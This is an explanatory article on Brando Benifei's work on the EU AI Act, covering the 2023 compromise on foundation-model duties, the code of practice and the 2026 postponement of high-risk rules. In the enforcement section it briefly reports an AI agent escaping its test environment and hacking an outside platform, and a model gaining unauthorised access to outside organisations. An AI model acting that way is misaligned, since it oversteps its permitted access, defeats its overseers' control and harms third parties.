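# Brando Benifei and the EU AI Act: from the 2023 compromises to the 2026 delay

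## Benifei's role and how the AI Act works

Brando Benifei is an Italian Member of the European Parliament (MEP) from the Partito Democratico, a centre-left party in Parliament's Socialists and Democrats (S&D) group. He and one colleague led Parliament's work on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its requirements begin to apply later, in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for systems used in sensitive settings such as hiring and surgery, and has separate rules for companies that make the large models behind products like ChatGPT.

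Governments and companies have particularly contested how much the Act should require of model makers and when the duties for high-risk systems should begin. Benifei negotiated on both issues, in different posts and with different powers.

### Benifei's offices

In the 2019 to 2024 Parliament, Benifei headed his party's delegation and represented the S&D group in a special committee on AI, according to the European Commission's profile *Brando Benifei*. Two committees shared the work on the AI Act. The European Parliament's summary of the bill's progress, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), lists Benifei as rapporteur for the internal market committee (IMCO) and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group, as rapporteur for the civil liberties committee (LIBE). As co-rapporteurs, they were responsible for drafting Parliament's position on the bill and then leading its negotiators.

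Benifei won a third term in 2024, but his main posts are now outside the internal market committee, where he is only a substitute member. AI Week's biography *Brando Benifei* describes him as his group's coordinator on international trade and chair of Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States.

Benifei remained involved with the Act through a working group that the internal market and civil liberties committees set up to monitor how the Commission and the member states apply it. *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers* (Kroet, 2024) reported in October 2024 that he and McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, had been chosen as co-chairs. Benifei represents the internal market committee, and McNamara represents civil liberties. McNamara had entered the European Parliament only that July, so only Benifei had helped write the law.

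The group first met on 24 October 2024. It hears from Commission officials and outside experts, mostly in private, and the co-chairs report to their committees. In one such report, in December 2024, Benifei told the internal market committee that some measures in the first draft of the code of practice for general-purpose models needed clarifying and strengthening, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*. The post gives him a platform and early information, but no power to amend the Act. An amendment can only start with a new Commission proposal.

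### How an EU law is made

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must then adopt the same text. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

Inside Parliament, a bill goes to a committee, though two committees handled this one jointly. The rapporteur writes a draft report proposing changes, other MEPs table amendments, and the committee votes. Benifei and Tudorache presented their draft in April 2022, and it drew more than 3,000 amendments, according to Futurium, a Commission website. Open Future noted that the draft, presented seven months before the release of ChatGPT, did not address general-purpose AI. The text that the full Parliament adopted as its position on 14 June 2023 included duties for the makers of foundation models, the term then in use for models broad enough to serve many tasks.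 The vote was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. The Council had settled its own position in December 2022.

Negotiators reconcile the two positions in trilogues, closed meetings of Parliament, Council and Commission. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, counts 973 of these meetings in the 2019–2024 term. Parliament's vote gives its team a mandate to negotiate. The rapporteur leads the team, the committee chair or a vice-chair presides over it, and each political group may send its own negotiator. Negotiators work from a four-column table, with one column for each institution's position and one for the compromise text, which they fill in as they agree.

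Eunews (2024) reported that the last negotiating session on the AI Act ran for 36 hours between 6 and 8 December 2023. The agreed text then went back to the committees, which vote on such a text as a whole, and then to the full Parliament. MEPs can still propose amendments at that stage, but any that pass reopen the talks with the Council, so in practice the choice is close to yes or no. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 21 May.

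A rapporteur therefore has a good deal of influence, because he writes the first draft and speaks for Parliament, but he has to defend a mandate that other members voted for and needs a majority for whatever he brings back. Benifei faced these limits in the negotiations over police use of facial recognition. Parliament had voted to ban real-time biometric identification in public places, while the governments wanted broad exceptions. The final text allows police to use it in narrowly defined cases. A few days after the March vote, Benifei called this a victory for Parliament in an interview with Baccini (2024), *Benifei*, but conceded that it fell short of the total ban.

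Each political group without the rapporteurship names a shadow rapporteur. According to the European Parliament's guide *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*, shadows coordinate their group's amendments and represent the group in the negotiations. They do not lead the drafting, and their leverage lies mostly in the votes their group can bring or withhold. Since 2024, they may not chair Parliament's negotiating team either.

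Häge and Ringe (2020), in *Top-down or bottom-up?*, interviewed practitioners and analysed appointments in the 2009–2014 Parliament. They found that shadow rapporteurs mostly select themselves rather than waiting for their leaders to assign them. If that still holds, an MEP who becomes shadow rapporteur on a bill probably wanted the role, but the appointment doesn't show what the MEP wanted from the bill.

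The secrecy of trilogues limits what outsiders can know about a negotiator's conduct. Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing the content of the talks, and Del Monte cites an EU court ruling that faulted the lack of detailed and uniform minutes. Outsiders can see the mandate, the final text, the recorded votes and what the negotiators told journalists, but usually not who first offered a concession or who opposed it.

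### What the Act regulates

The Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. The top category is banned, and in the original law it covered eight practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. Most AI systems fall into the bottom category, which carries no new duties.

High-risk systems are the category just below banned ones, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 6* lists the full conditions.

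The Annex I route covers products regulated by the existing EU safety laws listed in Annex I, including the laws on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under this route if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if the relevant law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. One example is an AI safety component in robot-assisted surgery.

The Annex III route depends on what the system is for. The annex lists sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment, credit, border control and policing. Software that sorts CVs for a recruiter falls under Annex III, although no product safety law applies to recruitment software.

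A system listed in Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. A tool that only converts CVs into one format could plausibly qualify for this exemption. The Act always treats listed systems that profile people as high-risk, including tools that profile job applicants. The company decides for itself whether its system is exempt, but must document its assessment and register the system.

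Makers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and technical documentation, and provide for human oversight. They must also meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it. Benifei took a particular interest in the workplace. He told Baccini that the Commission's proposal did not give workers the right to know when an AI system is in use on the job, and that Parliament had added it.

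Two further sets of rules apply alongside those for high-risk systems. The first covers transparency for systems that could mislead people. For example, companies must label deepfakes. The second covers general-purpose AI models, the Act's final name for foundation models, and applies to the model itself, whatever anyone later builds with it. Every maker must respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of the most powerful models, those that could pose what the Act calls systemic risk, must also run evaluations, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models in the December 2023 deal.

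### The original timetable and the missing standards

The Act gave each part its own starting date. Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) reproduces the provision that set these dates, as the legislators first adopted it.

| Date | What was to begin |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties for Annex III high-risk systems (such as CV-sorting software), and most remaining rules |
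| 2 August 2027 | Duties for Annex I high-risk systems (such as AI in surgical robots) |

Some accounts from 2024 don't distinguish between the last two rows. The European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*, issued on the day of the vote, gave 36 months for high-risk systems in general. Under the law, only the Annex I systems had 36 months, and the recruiter's software had 24.

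Those two years were meant to give companies enough time to prepare, but much of the preparation depended on documents that did not yet exist. The Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms. For example, it requires accuracy and good data without specifying how a company should measure either. Harmonised standards are meant to provide this detail. They are technical specifications that the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. The Commission requested AI standards in May 2023, in ten areas including risk management and cybersecurity.

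A harmonised standard helps a company legally as well as practically. If the maker of CV-sorting software follows one on data quality, authorities must presume that the software meets the Act's data requirements, as far as the standard covers them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so a regulator who doubts the software has to show that it breaks the law. Without a standard, the company must work out for itself what the requirement means and then defend its reading. That is more complex and expensive, as Smith pointed out in a newsletter on the delay.

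The standards were late. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief published by the JRC, the Commission's research centre, soon after the Act was adopted, already described drafting as slower than expected. Committees had struggled to agree even on what each document should cover. They could take only part of what they needed from existing international standards, which tend to protect the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the people affected by it. The standards were due by August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC postponed them to 2026, the year the Annex III duties were to start. A finished standard brings no presumption of conformity until the Commission has reviewed it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

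The argument about dates arose because the law set exact deadlines, while the standards had to wait for committees to reach consensus. A company could fairly complain that it faced a duty before it had the promised means of showing compliance. The legislators eventually accepted the point. Recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to late standards and late national authorities. However, the recital is the lawmakers' own justification and does not quantify the burden.

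A fair reply is that standards are only one way to comply with the Act, and the original timetable did not make the duties depend on them. Job applicants and patients are also worse off when safeguards start later. If late standards are enough to move a deadline, the drafting committees, which include industry experts, gain some influence over when the law begins to apply. The dispute is largely about how much harder compliance is without standards, and who should bear that difficulty until they are ready.

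The standards now in preparation cover only high-risk systems. Model makers instead have a voluntary code of practice, which gives them guidance but no presumption of conformity. The delay in the standards therefore has no direct bearing on how strictly the Act should treat foundation models, and Benifei's record on the two issues should be described separately.

In March 2024, Benifei suggested to Baccini that governments offer companies economic incentives to follow the rules before they became mandatory, and said this should start at once. Two years later, he was negotiating a postponement of the rules as his group's shadow rapporteur. Had he changed his mind, or was he bargaining over a delay he still disliked? And what had he given up on foundation models to get the December 2023 deal?

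## The 2023 compromise on foundation models and its results

To get the December 2023 deal, Benifei gave up most of the safety duties that Parliament had wanted for ordinary foundation models. He kept most of those duties for the largest models, and kept them in the law itself, against the wishes of the French, German and Italian governments. The practical detail went into a voluntary code, and by early 2025 he was complaining that its drafters were undoing part of the deal.

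### Parliament's June 2023 position

Parliament wanted the same core duties for every maker of a foundation model, whatever the model's size. Article 28b of its amendments, which *AI act* reproduces in full, listed them. Before releasing a model, the maker would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democratic institutions. It would also have had to check its training data for bias, test the model with the help of independent experts, run a quality management system, register the model in an EU database and give technical documentation to companies building on the model. Makers of generative models would also have had to add safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

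Parliament's version of the Act exempted most open-source AI components but not foundation models, so a small non-profit giving its model away would have faced the same obligations as OpenAI.

The Council's text of December 2022 took a different approach. It dealt with general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, and left the details to implementing acts, which the Commission adopts later under the supervision of national experts. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the deal from December 2023, a model maker could have avoided the Council's rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of use.

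### The November deadlock

Spain held the Council presidency in late 2023 and negotiated for the member states. It was ready to accept stricter rules for the most powerful models, but France, Germany and Italy were not. On 18 November, the three governments circulated a joint paper, which Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* summarised. They wanted model makers to follow a code of conduct and publish technical sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines, and sanctions would come only after repeated breaches.

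The three governments' central argument was that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", as TechInformed quoted the paper. There is a good case for this. The Act sets duties according to a system's purpose, and a model on its own does not yet have one. The same model can draft holiday emails or rank job applicants. Only the second use calls for strict rules, and the Act already places those on whoever builds the recruitment tool. That company knows its users and can test for the harms they face, while the model's maker has to guess. The governments also objected to "un-tested norms", and a code of conduct is easier to rewrite than a regulation when the technology changes every few months.

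France and Germany had industrial reasons too. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi told Tech Policy Press that they were sceptical because they had start-ups, such as Mistral AI, trying to compete with the large technology companies. A start-up may have to take engineers off other work to meet a new legal duty that Google can give to its existing compliance department.

The main reply is that some faults arise in training, where downstream companies can neither see nor repair them. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) argued that the maker can fix such a fault once, while its customers would have to fix it a thousand times. This is convincing for weaknesses that are present wherever a model is used, such as poor security or a tendency to help write malware, but less so for harms that depend on context, such as an unfair ranking of job applicants.

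Benifei spoke about the deadlock on 15 November, three days before the joint paper circulated. He told a privacy conference that Parliament wanted an agreement and felt the urgency, adding, "We can decide not to decide on every aspect", according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament will not compromise on fundamental rights*. The same day he raised a possible solution, removing foundation models from the text and leaving them to a future AI council and to implementing acts. He did not rule this out, though he said "delegating is not the desired scenario".

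He objected largely to who would decide, since Parliament has little say over implementing acts. The campaign site Don't Spy EU also reported that he wanted parliamentary oversight and opposed delegating key decisions to the AI Office, the planned supervisor for models.

Parliament had begun to retreat from Article 28b more than a week before the final trilogue. At a technical meeting on 27 November, its negotiators said they could accept a code of conduct if the law also set some basic obligations, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. They now asked for binding rules on testing and cybersecurity only for models with systemic risk, a position close to the eventual deal.

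The presidency answered that it did not intend to go beyond codes. Yet its note to the governments a day later, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), contained legal duties for all models and extra ones for the most powerful, with codes as the means of showing compliance. Negotiators still had to settle the scale and content of the duties. Baccini (2023) reported in *22 hours not enough* that on 6 December, minutes before the last trilogue began, Benifei still spoke of "significant disagreements" with the Council, including over safety checks for the most powerful models.

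### The December deal

Negotiators agreed on the rules for models in the first 22 hours of that trilogue, before they turned to policing. The basic duties apply to every maker of a general-purpose model. Besides the copyright policy and the summary of training content, makers must keep technical documentation and give companies that build on the model the information they need.

The Act treats open-source models more lightly. A developer who releases a model under a free licence and publishes its parameters (the numbers set during training) does not have to supply the technical documentation. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory, as Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) noted during the talks. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

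Makers of models with systemic risk must reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against cyberattack. They must also evaluate the models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The law presumes that a model belongs in this top tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic sums a computer performs. A common estimate of that total is

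training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a little under two thirds of the threshold. Its maker has only the basic duties, unless the Commission designates the model. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. The smaller model would also exceed the threshold if its maker trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

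Negotiators had discussed figures from 10^21 to 10^26. The presidency's note of 28 November used 10^26, which neither of these models would have reached, so the final figure covered considerably more models than the Council's opening offer would have.

Training compute is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* pointed out that smaller models trained on more and better data could already outperform larger ones, so a fixed threshold would become less reliable over time. The legislators partly allowed for this by letting the Commission change the threshold and designate models below it as posing systemic risk based on other criteria, such as their capabilities or number of business users. The maker of a model above the threshold can also argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

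### What Parliament conceded and kept

| Subject | Parliament, June 2023 | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing risks | All models | Systemic-risk models only |
| Testing | All models, with independent experts | Systemic-risk models only, with no legal duty to use outsiders |
| Cybersecurity | All models | Systemic-risk models only |
| Bias checks on training data | All models | No separate duty |
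| Energy | Design models to use less | Document consumption |
| Information for companies building on the model | All models | All except open-source models without systemic risk |
| Quality management and EU registration | All models | Dropped, though makers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission |
| Safeguards against illegal output | All generative models | No general duty for models |
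| Training-data summary | Copyrighted material, generative models | All training content, all models |
| Copyright policy | None | All models |
| AI Office | Independent EU body | Part of the Commission |

Parliament's largest concession was on coverage, as the final rules dropped almost every safety duty for models below the threshold and left mainly paperwork and copyright duties. Parliament also did not get the independent supervisor it had asked for. It kept most of its demands for models above the threshold. The final copyright rules went further than Parliament's own text.

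Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach to models "seems to have prevailed". That is right when the outcome is compared with the French, German and Italian paper, because makers have legal duties and face fines, but it overstates Parliament's success when the comparison is with Article 28b. Benifei also got only part of what he wanted on delegation. The duties are in the Act, but the makers, outside experts and Commission officials who worked on the code would decide much of what those duties mean in practice.

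Outsiders also cannot tell how much of this was Benifei's own choice, because he negotiated alongside Tudorache and for a majority that included centre-right and liberal members. He did not complain in public. He said that night that the talks had been "long and intense, but the effort was worth it", and credited the "resilience of the European Parliament".

Benifei gave a fuller account two years later in *La costruzione dell’AI Act* (Benifei, 2025), an Italian article for the BioLaw Journal. He recalled that the Council feared duties on general-purpose models would penalise European developers, while Parliament insisted on recognising the models' systemic role, with proportionate obligations along the supply chain. He described the result as graduated duties for high-impact models and an AI Office that coordinates but stays inside the Commission. He called this arrangement a first step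 towards properly integrated governance.

The article is useful for understanding Benifei's reasoning, but it makes Parliament's position look more consistent than it was. He credits Parliament with adding stricter measures for systemic models and sparing open-source developers disproportionate burdens. In June 2023, however, Parliament's position had no separate tier for systemic models and expressly denied foundation models the open-source exemption. Benifei presents some of the terms Parliament settled for as its aims. He may well have come to prefer them to Parliament's original position, since small open-source developers were never the main worry, but the article does not mention the safety duties that Parliament dropped.

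### Too weak or too strict?

Hacker welcomed the deal but called its minimum standards "extremely toothless". He wanted to require cybersecurity, safeguards against illegal content and adversarial testing for all foundation models, and to set the systemic-risk threshold at 10^24. Both models in the calculation above would then be subject to the full duties. By his count, only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two others exceeded 10^25 at the time, while the models behind the free version of ChatGPT and its main rivals did not. In *Base model regulation in the AI Act*, Fox (2023), of a Berlin think tank on AI risks, also thought the deal was the right step but saw gaps in it.

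The Commission's power to designate smaller models partly addresses this criticism, and a fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow. But designation depends on officials noticing a dangerous model and being willing to act. Hacker's point about cybersecurity is harder to answer, because a flaw in a popular mid-sized model can spread to thousands of products, and the Act gives the model's maker no general duty to secure it.

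Industry groups, by contrast, attacked the deal as hasty. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by large technology companies, said lawmakers should have paused until they understood what they were regulating. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, complained that negotiators had sacrificed "future-proof AI legislation" for a quick deal. It predicted that the Act's stringent obligations would slow innovation and drive European AI companies away. Fortune (2023) reported both reactions.

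Hacker cited an estimate by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, that compliance would add roughly 1% to the cost of developing a model trained with 10^24 operations. The estimate predates the detailed rules, so it is weak evidence for the exact figure. Still, the tiers answer much of the objection about cost, because a start-up with a modest model only has to provide documents and have a copyright policy, and the other obligations fall on companies that can pay for very large training runs. Castro's worry about haste is more convincing, because the negotiators picked a numerical threshold within weeks and nobody had shown that systemic risk begins at 10^25 operations.

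The three governments complained that rules for models abandon the Act's focus on uses, but *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* argued that systemic risks are by nature not tied to one use, so a risk-based law can reasonably address them in the model. That argument supports the rules for the top tier. It is also a reason to prefer the compromise to Article 28b, which treated every foundation model as a source of such risks.

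### The code of practice

The Act lets model makers show compliance by following a code of practice, so a narrow code could reduce their duties without changing the law. Benifei thought the third draft, published in March 2025, was doing this. On 25 March, he and other negotiators of the Act, including Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for Spain, wrote to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. They protested that the draft made it voluntary to assess and reduce several risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They wrote that this "was never the intention" and called reinterpreting a law through a code "dangerous, undemocratic".

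The drafting history partly supports the letter. The presidency's note of 28 November 2023 defined systemic risk without mentioning fundamental rights, but the agreed definition included them. The negotiators made this change in the last days of negotiation, so it is unlikely to have been an oversight. However, the definition covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Biased output, for example, also occurs in small models, so the drafters could argue that it falls outside the definition. The letter is good evidence of what the negotiators meant, but their text left room for the narrower reading.

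Benifei also saw a political cause, fearing "a caving into the U.S. political line" and a yielding to pressure from the large AI companies, according to *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025). He offered no direct evidence that American pressure had shaped the draft. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process at about the same time, complaining of industry's "exorbitant weight".

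The final code came out in July 2025, while some companies were asking the Commission to postpone the model rules as well. According to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, Benifei and McNamara cautiously welcomed the code as a compromise and "a necessary first layer of protection", but worried about how it would work in practice.

Most of the large companies signed the code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. So did Mistral, one of the start-ups whose interests had influenced the French position in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Because the duties are set out in the Act itself, Meta must still meet them and demonstrate compliance some other way.

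### Enforcement since August 2026

Model makers had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise them for another year. In effect, France, Germany and Italy got their initial period without sanctions, but it was short and fixed. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, order its maker to reduce risks, impose fines, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with companies as the "first tool of choice", with the formal powers in reserve. The 2026 delay to the high-risk rules did not change these powers.

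Staffing may limit how often the Commission uses its new enforcement powers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that the office had begun enforcing the rules. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reported in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) that the office's requests to the two companies concerned incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for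 sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to such cases. The difficulty goes back to the presidency's November 2023 draft, whose definition of a general-purpose model excluded research, development and prototyping before release. The final Act has a similar exclusion. Parliament's Article 28b would have required makers to reduce risks "prior and throughout development", which might have given the AI Office a firmer basis to act, although Parliament also tied compliance to a model's release. Neither side in 2023 had concentrated on models that could do serious damage before release.

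Benifei has since turned to who should pay for such damage. The Commission had proposed a separate AI liability directive but then withdrew it. In an October 2026 interview with Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), he discussed the gaps this left and the case for a new European approach.

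## The dispute over postponing the Act, 2023 to 2025

Benifei's earliest known position on the timetable was that parts of the Act should start early. On 21 June 2023, a week after Parliament adopted its negotiating position, he told a conference in Brussels that he planned to use the first trilogue to press for partial application of the law, possibly limited to certain kinds of system such as generative AI (Mangin, *‘AI Act’, Brando Benifei plans to raise issue*). He hoped to conclude the talks before the new year and begin implementation as soon as possible.

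The final Act partly met his request. Its rules for general-purpose models, which include the models behind generative AI, started a year before the first high-risk duties were due. Outsiders cannot tell whether his request was the reason.

Benifei raised timing again when the high-risk duties were about two years away. As in his interview with Baccini, he wanted companies to start adapting early, with public support. Alfieri reports in *European rules an added value also for companies* that he feared they would otherwise be stranded, as he thought some had been when the EU introduced its data protection law, the GDPR. Early adaptation did not solve the problem of missing standards, which by 2025 had become the main argument for delay.

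### The case for stopping the clock

Poland held the Council presidency in the first half of 2025 and put the idea to other governments on 6 June. Its secretary of state for digital affairs, Dariusz Standerski, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism to pause or postpone certain parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*. Table.Media's *AI Act* reported that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was "very open" to longer deadlines because the standards were late. Andrews noted that month, in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, that some countries had also not yet set up a lead regulator.

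In an open letter published on 3 July, nearly 50 chief executives of large European firms asked the Commission for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties and the rules for general-purpose models. PYMNTS named ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral among the companies. The general-purpose rules were due to start within a month, but the code of practice had not yet come out. In the passages Pinsent Masons quoted, the executives gave the purposes of the pause as "reasonable implementation by companies" and "further simplification of the new rules".

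Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's programme to cut red tape, joined them on 16 September. He called the Act a "source of uncertainty" (Nugent, 2025, *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*). He asked for a pause only in the high-risk rules, a narrower request than the companies'. He warned that legal uncertainty was slowing the use of AI and raising costs for European firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, ‘radical simplification’ of GDPR*).

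Denmark, which took over the Council presidency in July, kept pushing for a pause. In October its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, asked, "if they can't comply, what's the point?" She was referring to the missing standards and guidelines, according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*.

By then the maker of CV-sorting software had less than a year left to comply. Besides the standards, it lacked the Commission's guidelines on which systems counted as high-risk and, in some countries, a regulator to ask. It would face penalties if it guessed wrong about what the Act required, even though it had caused none of these problems.

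### What Benifei said in 2025

Most of Benifei's known remarks on the Act in 2025 were about matters other than postponement. Eunews reported in April that he feared yielding to American pressure over the draft code of practice, and his July statement with McNamara was also about the draft. In his BioLaw Journal article that autumn, he called for the Act to be applied effectively and for the authorities to have adequate resources, but did not discuss a delay.

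The article does explain why he thought the high-risk rules were urgent. He recalled hearing from people wrongly flagged as fraudsters by opaque welfare algorithms, and from workers shut out of jobs by automated selection. Annex III covers both kinds of use.

Benifei's clearest statement against delay is the S&D Group's *Safeguarding Europe’s Regulatory Leadership in the Upcoming Digital Omnibus* (2025), a letter that six of its members sent to Commission Vice-President Virkkunen on 11 November 2025, eight days before she presented the proposal. He signed it as "AI Act Rapporteur", although that role had ended when the Act became law. According to Stieffatre's *Social Democrats in European Parliament up in arms against European Commission’s desire*, the members were reacting to a leaked draft.

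They wrote that the group "firmly opposes any delay", which they said would create legal uncertainty and leave citizens exposed to the harms that the Act was meant to prevent. They also argued that the Commission was breaking its own commitments on good lawmaking by preparing to amend the law before it fully applied and without a factual assessment. They wanted the Commission to finish the standards and guidance quickly instead.

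The last point is the weakest. Everyone in the dispute wanted the standards sooner, but the drafting bodies were already behind schedule. The letter contains no plan for what companies should do if the standards were not ready by August 2026. The signatories opposed "any delay", which also ruled out a short one tied to a fixed date.

The letter's signatories also opposed other changes. Article 27 requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and the signatories called its removal a red line. They also opposed any change to the list of uses in Annex III. The Commission's proposal changed neither the article nor the list, but it did include the delay, lighter registration duties and wider permission to process sensitive data when checking for bias, all of which the signatories had criticised.

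Between 19 November and the end of 2025, Benifei appears to have made no dated public statement on the delay. Two parliamentary committees discussed the package on 3 December, and Agence Europe predicted a "long, difficult and potentially explosive" debate in *MEPs prepare ground for delicate debate on digital simplification ‘omnibus’*. Agence Europe's *European Parliament up in arms over Commission's plan* reported that Liberal and Green members had objected to weakening the high-risk rules, but this is not evidence of Benifei's own arguments. The only record of his resistance in 2025 is therefore one group letter, which shows what he endorsed but not which parts he wrote or cared about most.

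### The Commission's reversal

The day after the chief executives' letter, a journalist asked the Commission whether it would pause the Act. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied, "There is no stop the clock", according to the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He said that Parliament and the Council had set legal deadlines and that the Commission's job was to enforce them.

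Regnier's answer was firm about the existing law but did not rule out a proposal to change it, and he mentioned that a simplification package was coming later in the year. Virkkunen had already said in June that "we should not rule out postponing some parts" if standards and guidelines were late, PYMNTS reported. Another journalist at the July briefing asked about a new interview in which Virkkunen had reportedly promised a decision within weeks and said companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. Regnier did not contradict her, and said the standards "will be ready when they will be ready".

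The Commission's signals remained mixed in September. One of its directors, Yvo Volman, told MEPs that there would be no "overall moratorium", Euronews reported in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). His statement did not rule out a pause in only the high-risk rules. Virkkunen said she would like to keep to the original timetable but stressed that standards and national authorities had to be in place. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* that the Commission was meanwhile considering whether to propose a delay before the end of the year.

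The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November, as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI. This clearly reversed Regnier's statement in July. It was less of a change for Virkkunen, who since June had made the timetable subject to the same condition and could now point out that it had not been met. Political pressure had also grown. Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement of application* listed the United States among its sources and described the Commission as anxious to present the changes as minor.

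### How the proposed delay would have worked

Under the Commission's plan, the new start dates would depend on when it decided that enough help with compliance was available. That help could be harmonised standards, common specifications (technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself) or Commission guidelines. The duties for Annex III systems, such as CV-sorting software, would begin six months after that decision, and those for Annex I systems, such as AI in surgical robots, would begin twelve months after it.

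If the decision came late or never came, the duties would still start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. In each case the duties would apply from whichever date came first:

Annex III start = the earlier of (decision + 6 months) and 2 December 2027

Annex I start = the earlier of (decision + 12 months) and 2 August 2028

| Commission's decision | Annex III duties begin | Annex I duties begin |
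|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 (final date) | 1 July 2028 |
| 1 November 2027 | 2 December 2027 (final date) | 2 August 2028 (final date) |
| Never | 2 December 2027 (final date) | 2 August 2028 (final date) |

If the decision came on 1 March 2027, the rules would apply to the recruitment software about 13 months later than under the original Act, and to the surgical robot about seven months later. If it came on 1 November, the software's maker would have only a month to comply after receiving the promised help.

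The European Commission's summary, *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025), told companies that they would have to apply the rules only "once the necessary support tools and standards are in place". But the final dates limited the delay to 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I, after which the rules would apply even if the tools and standards were not ready.

### Could companies comply without standards?

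DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) put industry's case most strongly. The trade association argued that without standards, guidance and working authorities, "compliance is not realistically possible".

This argument is most convincing for products that an outside body must assess before sale. The maker of a surgical robot cannot complete that assessment until governments have approved a body to do it, and the Commission confirmed that those approvals were running late. But these products already had an extra year. Makers of Annex III systems had no extra year, though they generally assess their own systems. The recruitment software company could test for bias, keep logs and write its documentation without a standard, so the lack of standards made compliance harder and less certain for Annex III makers, but not impossible.

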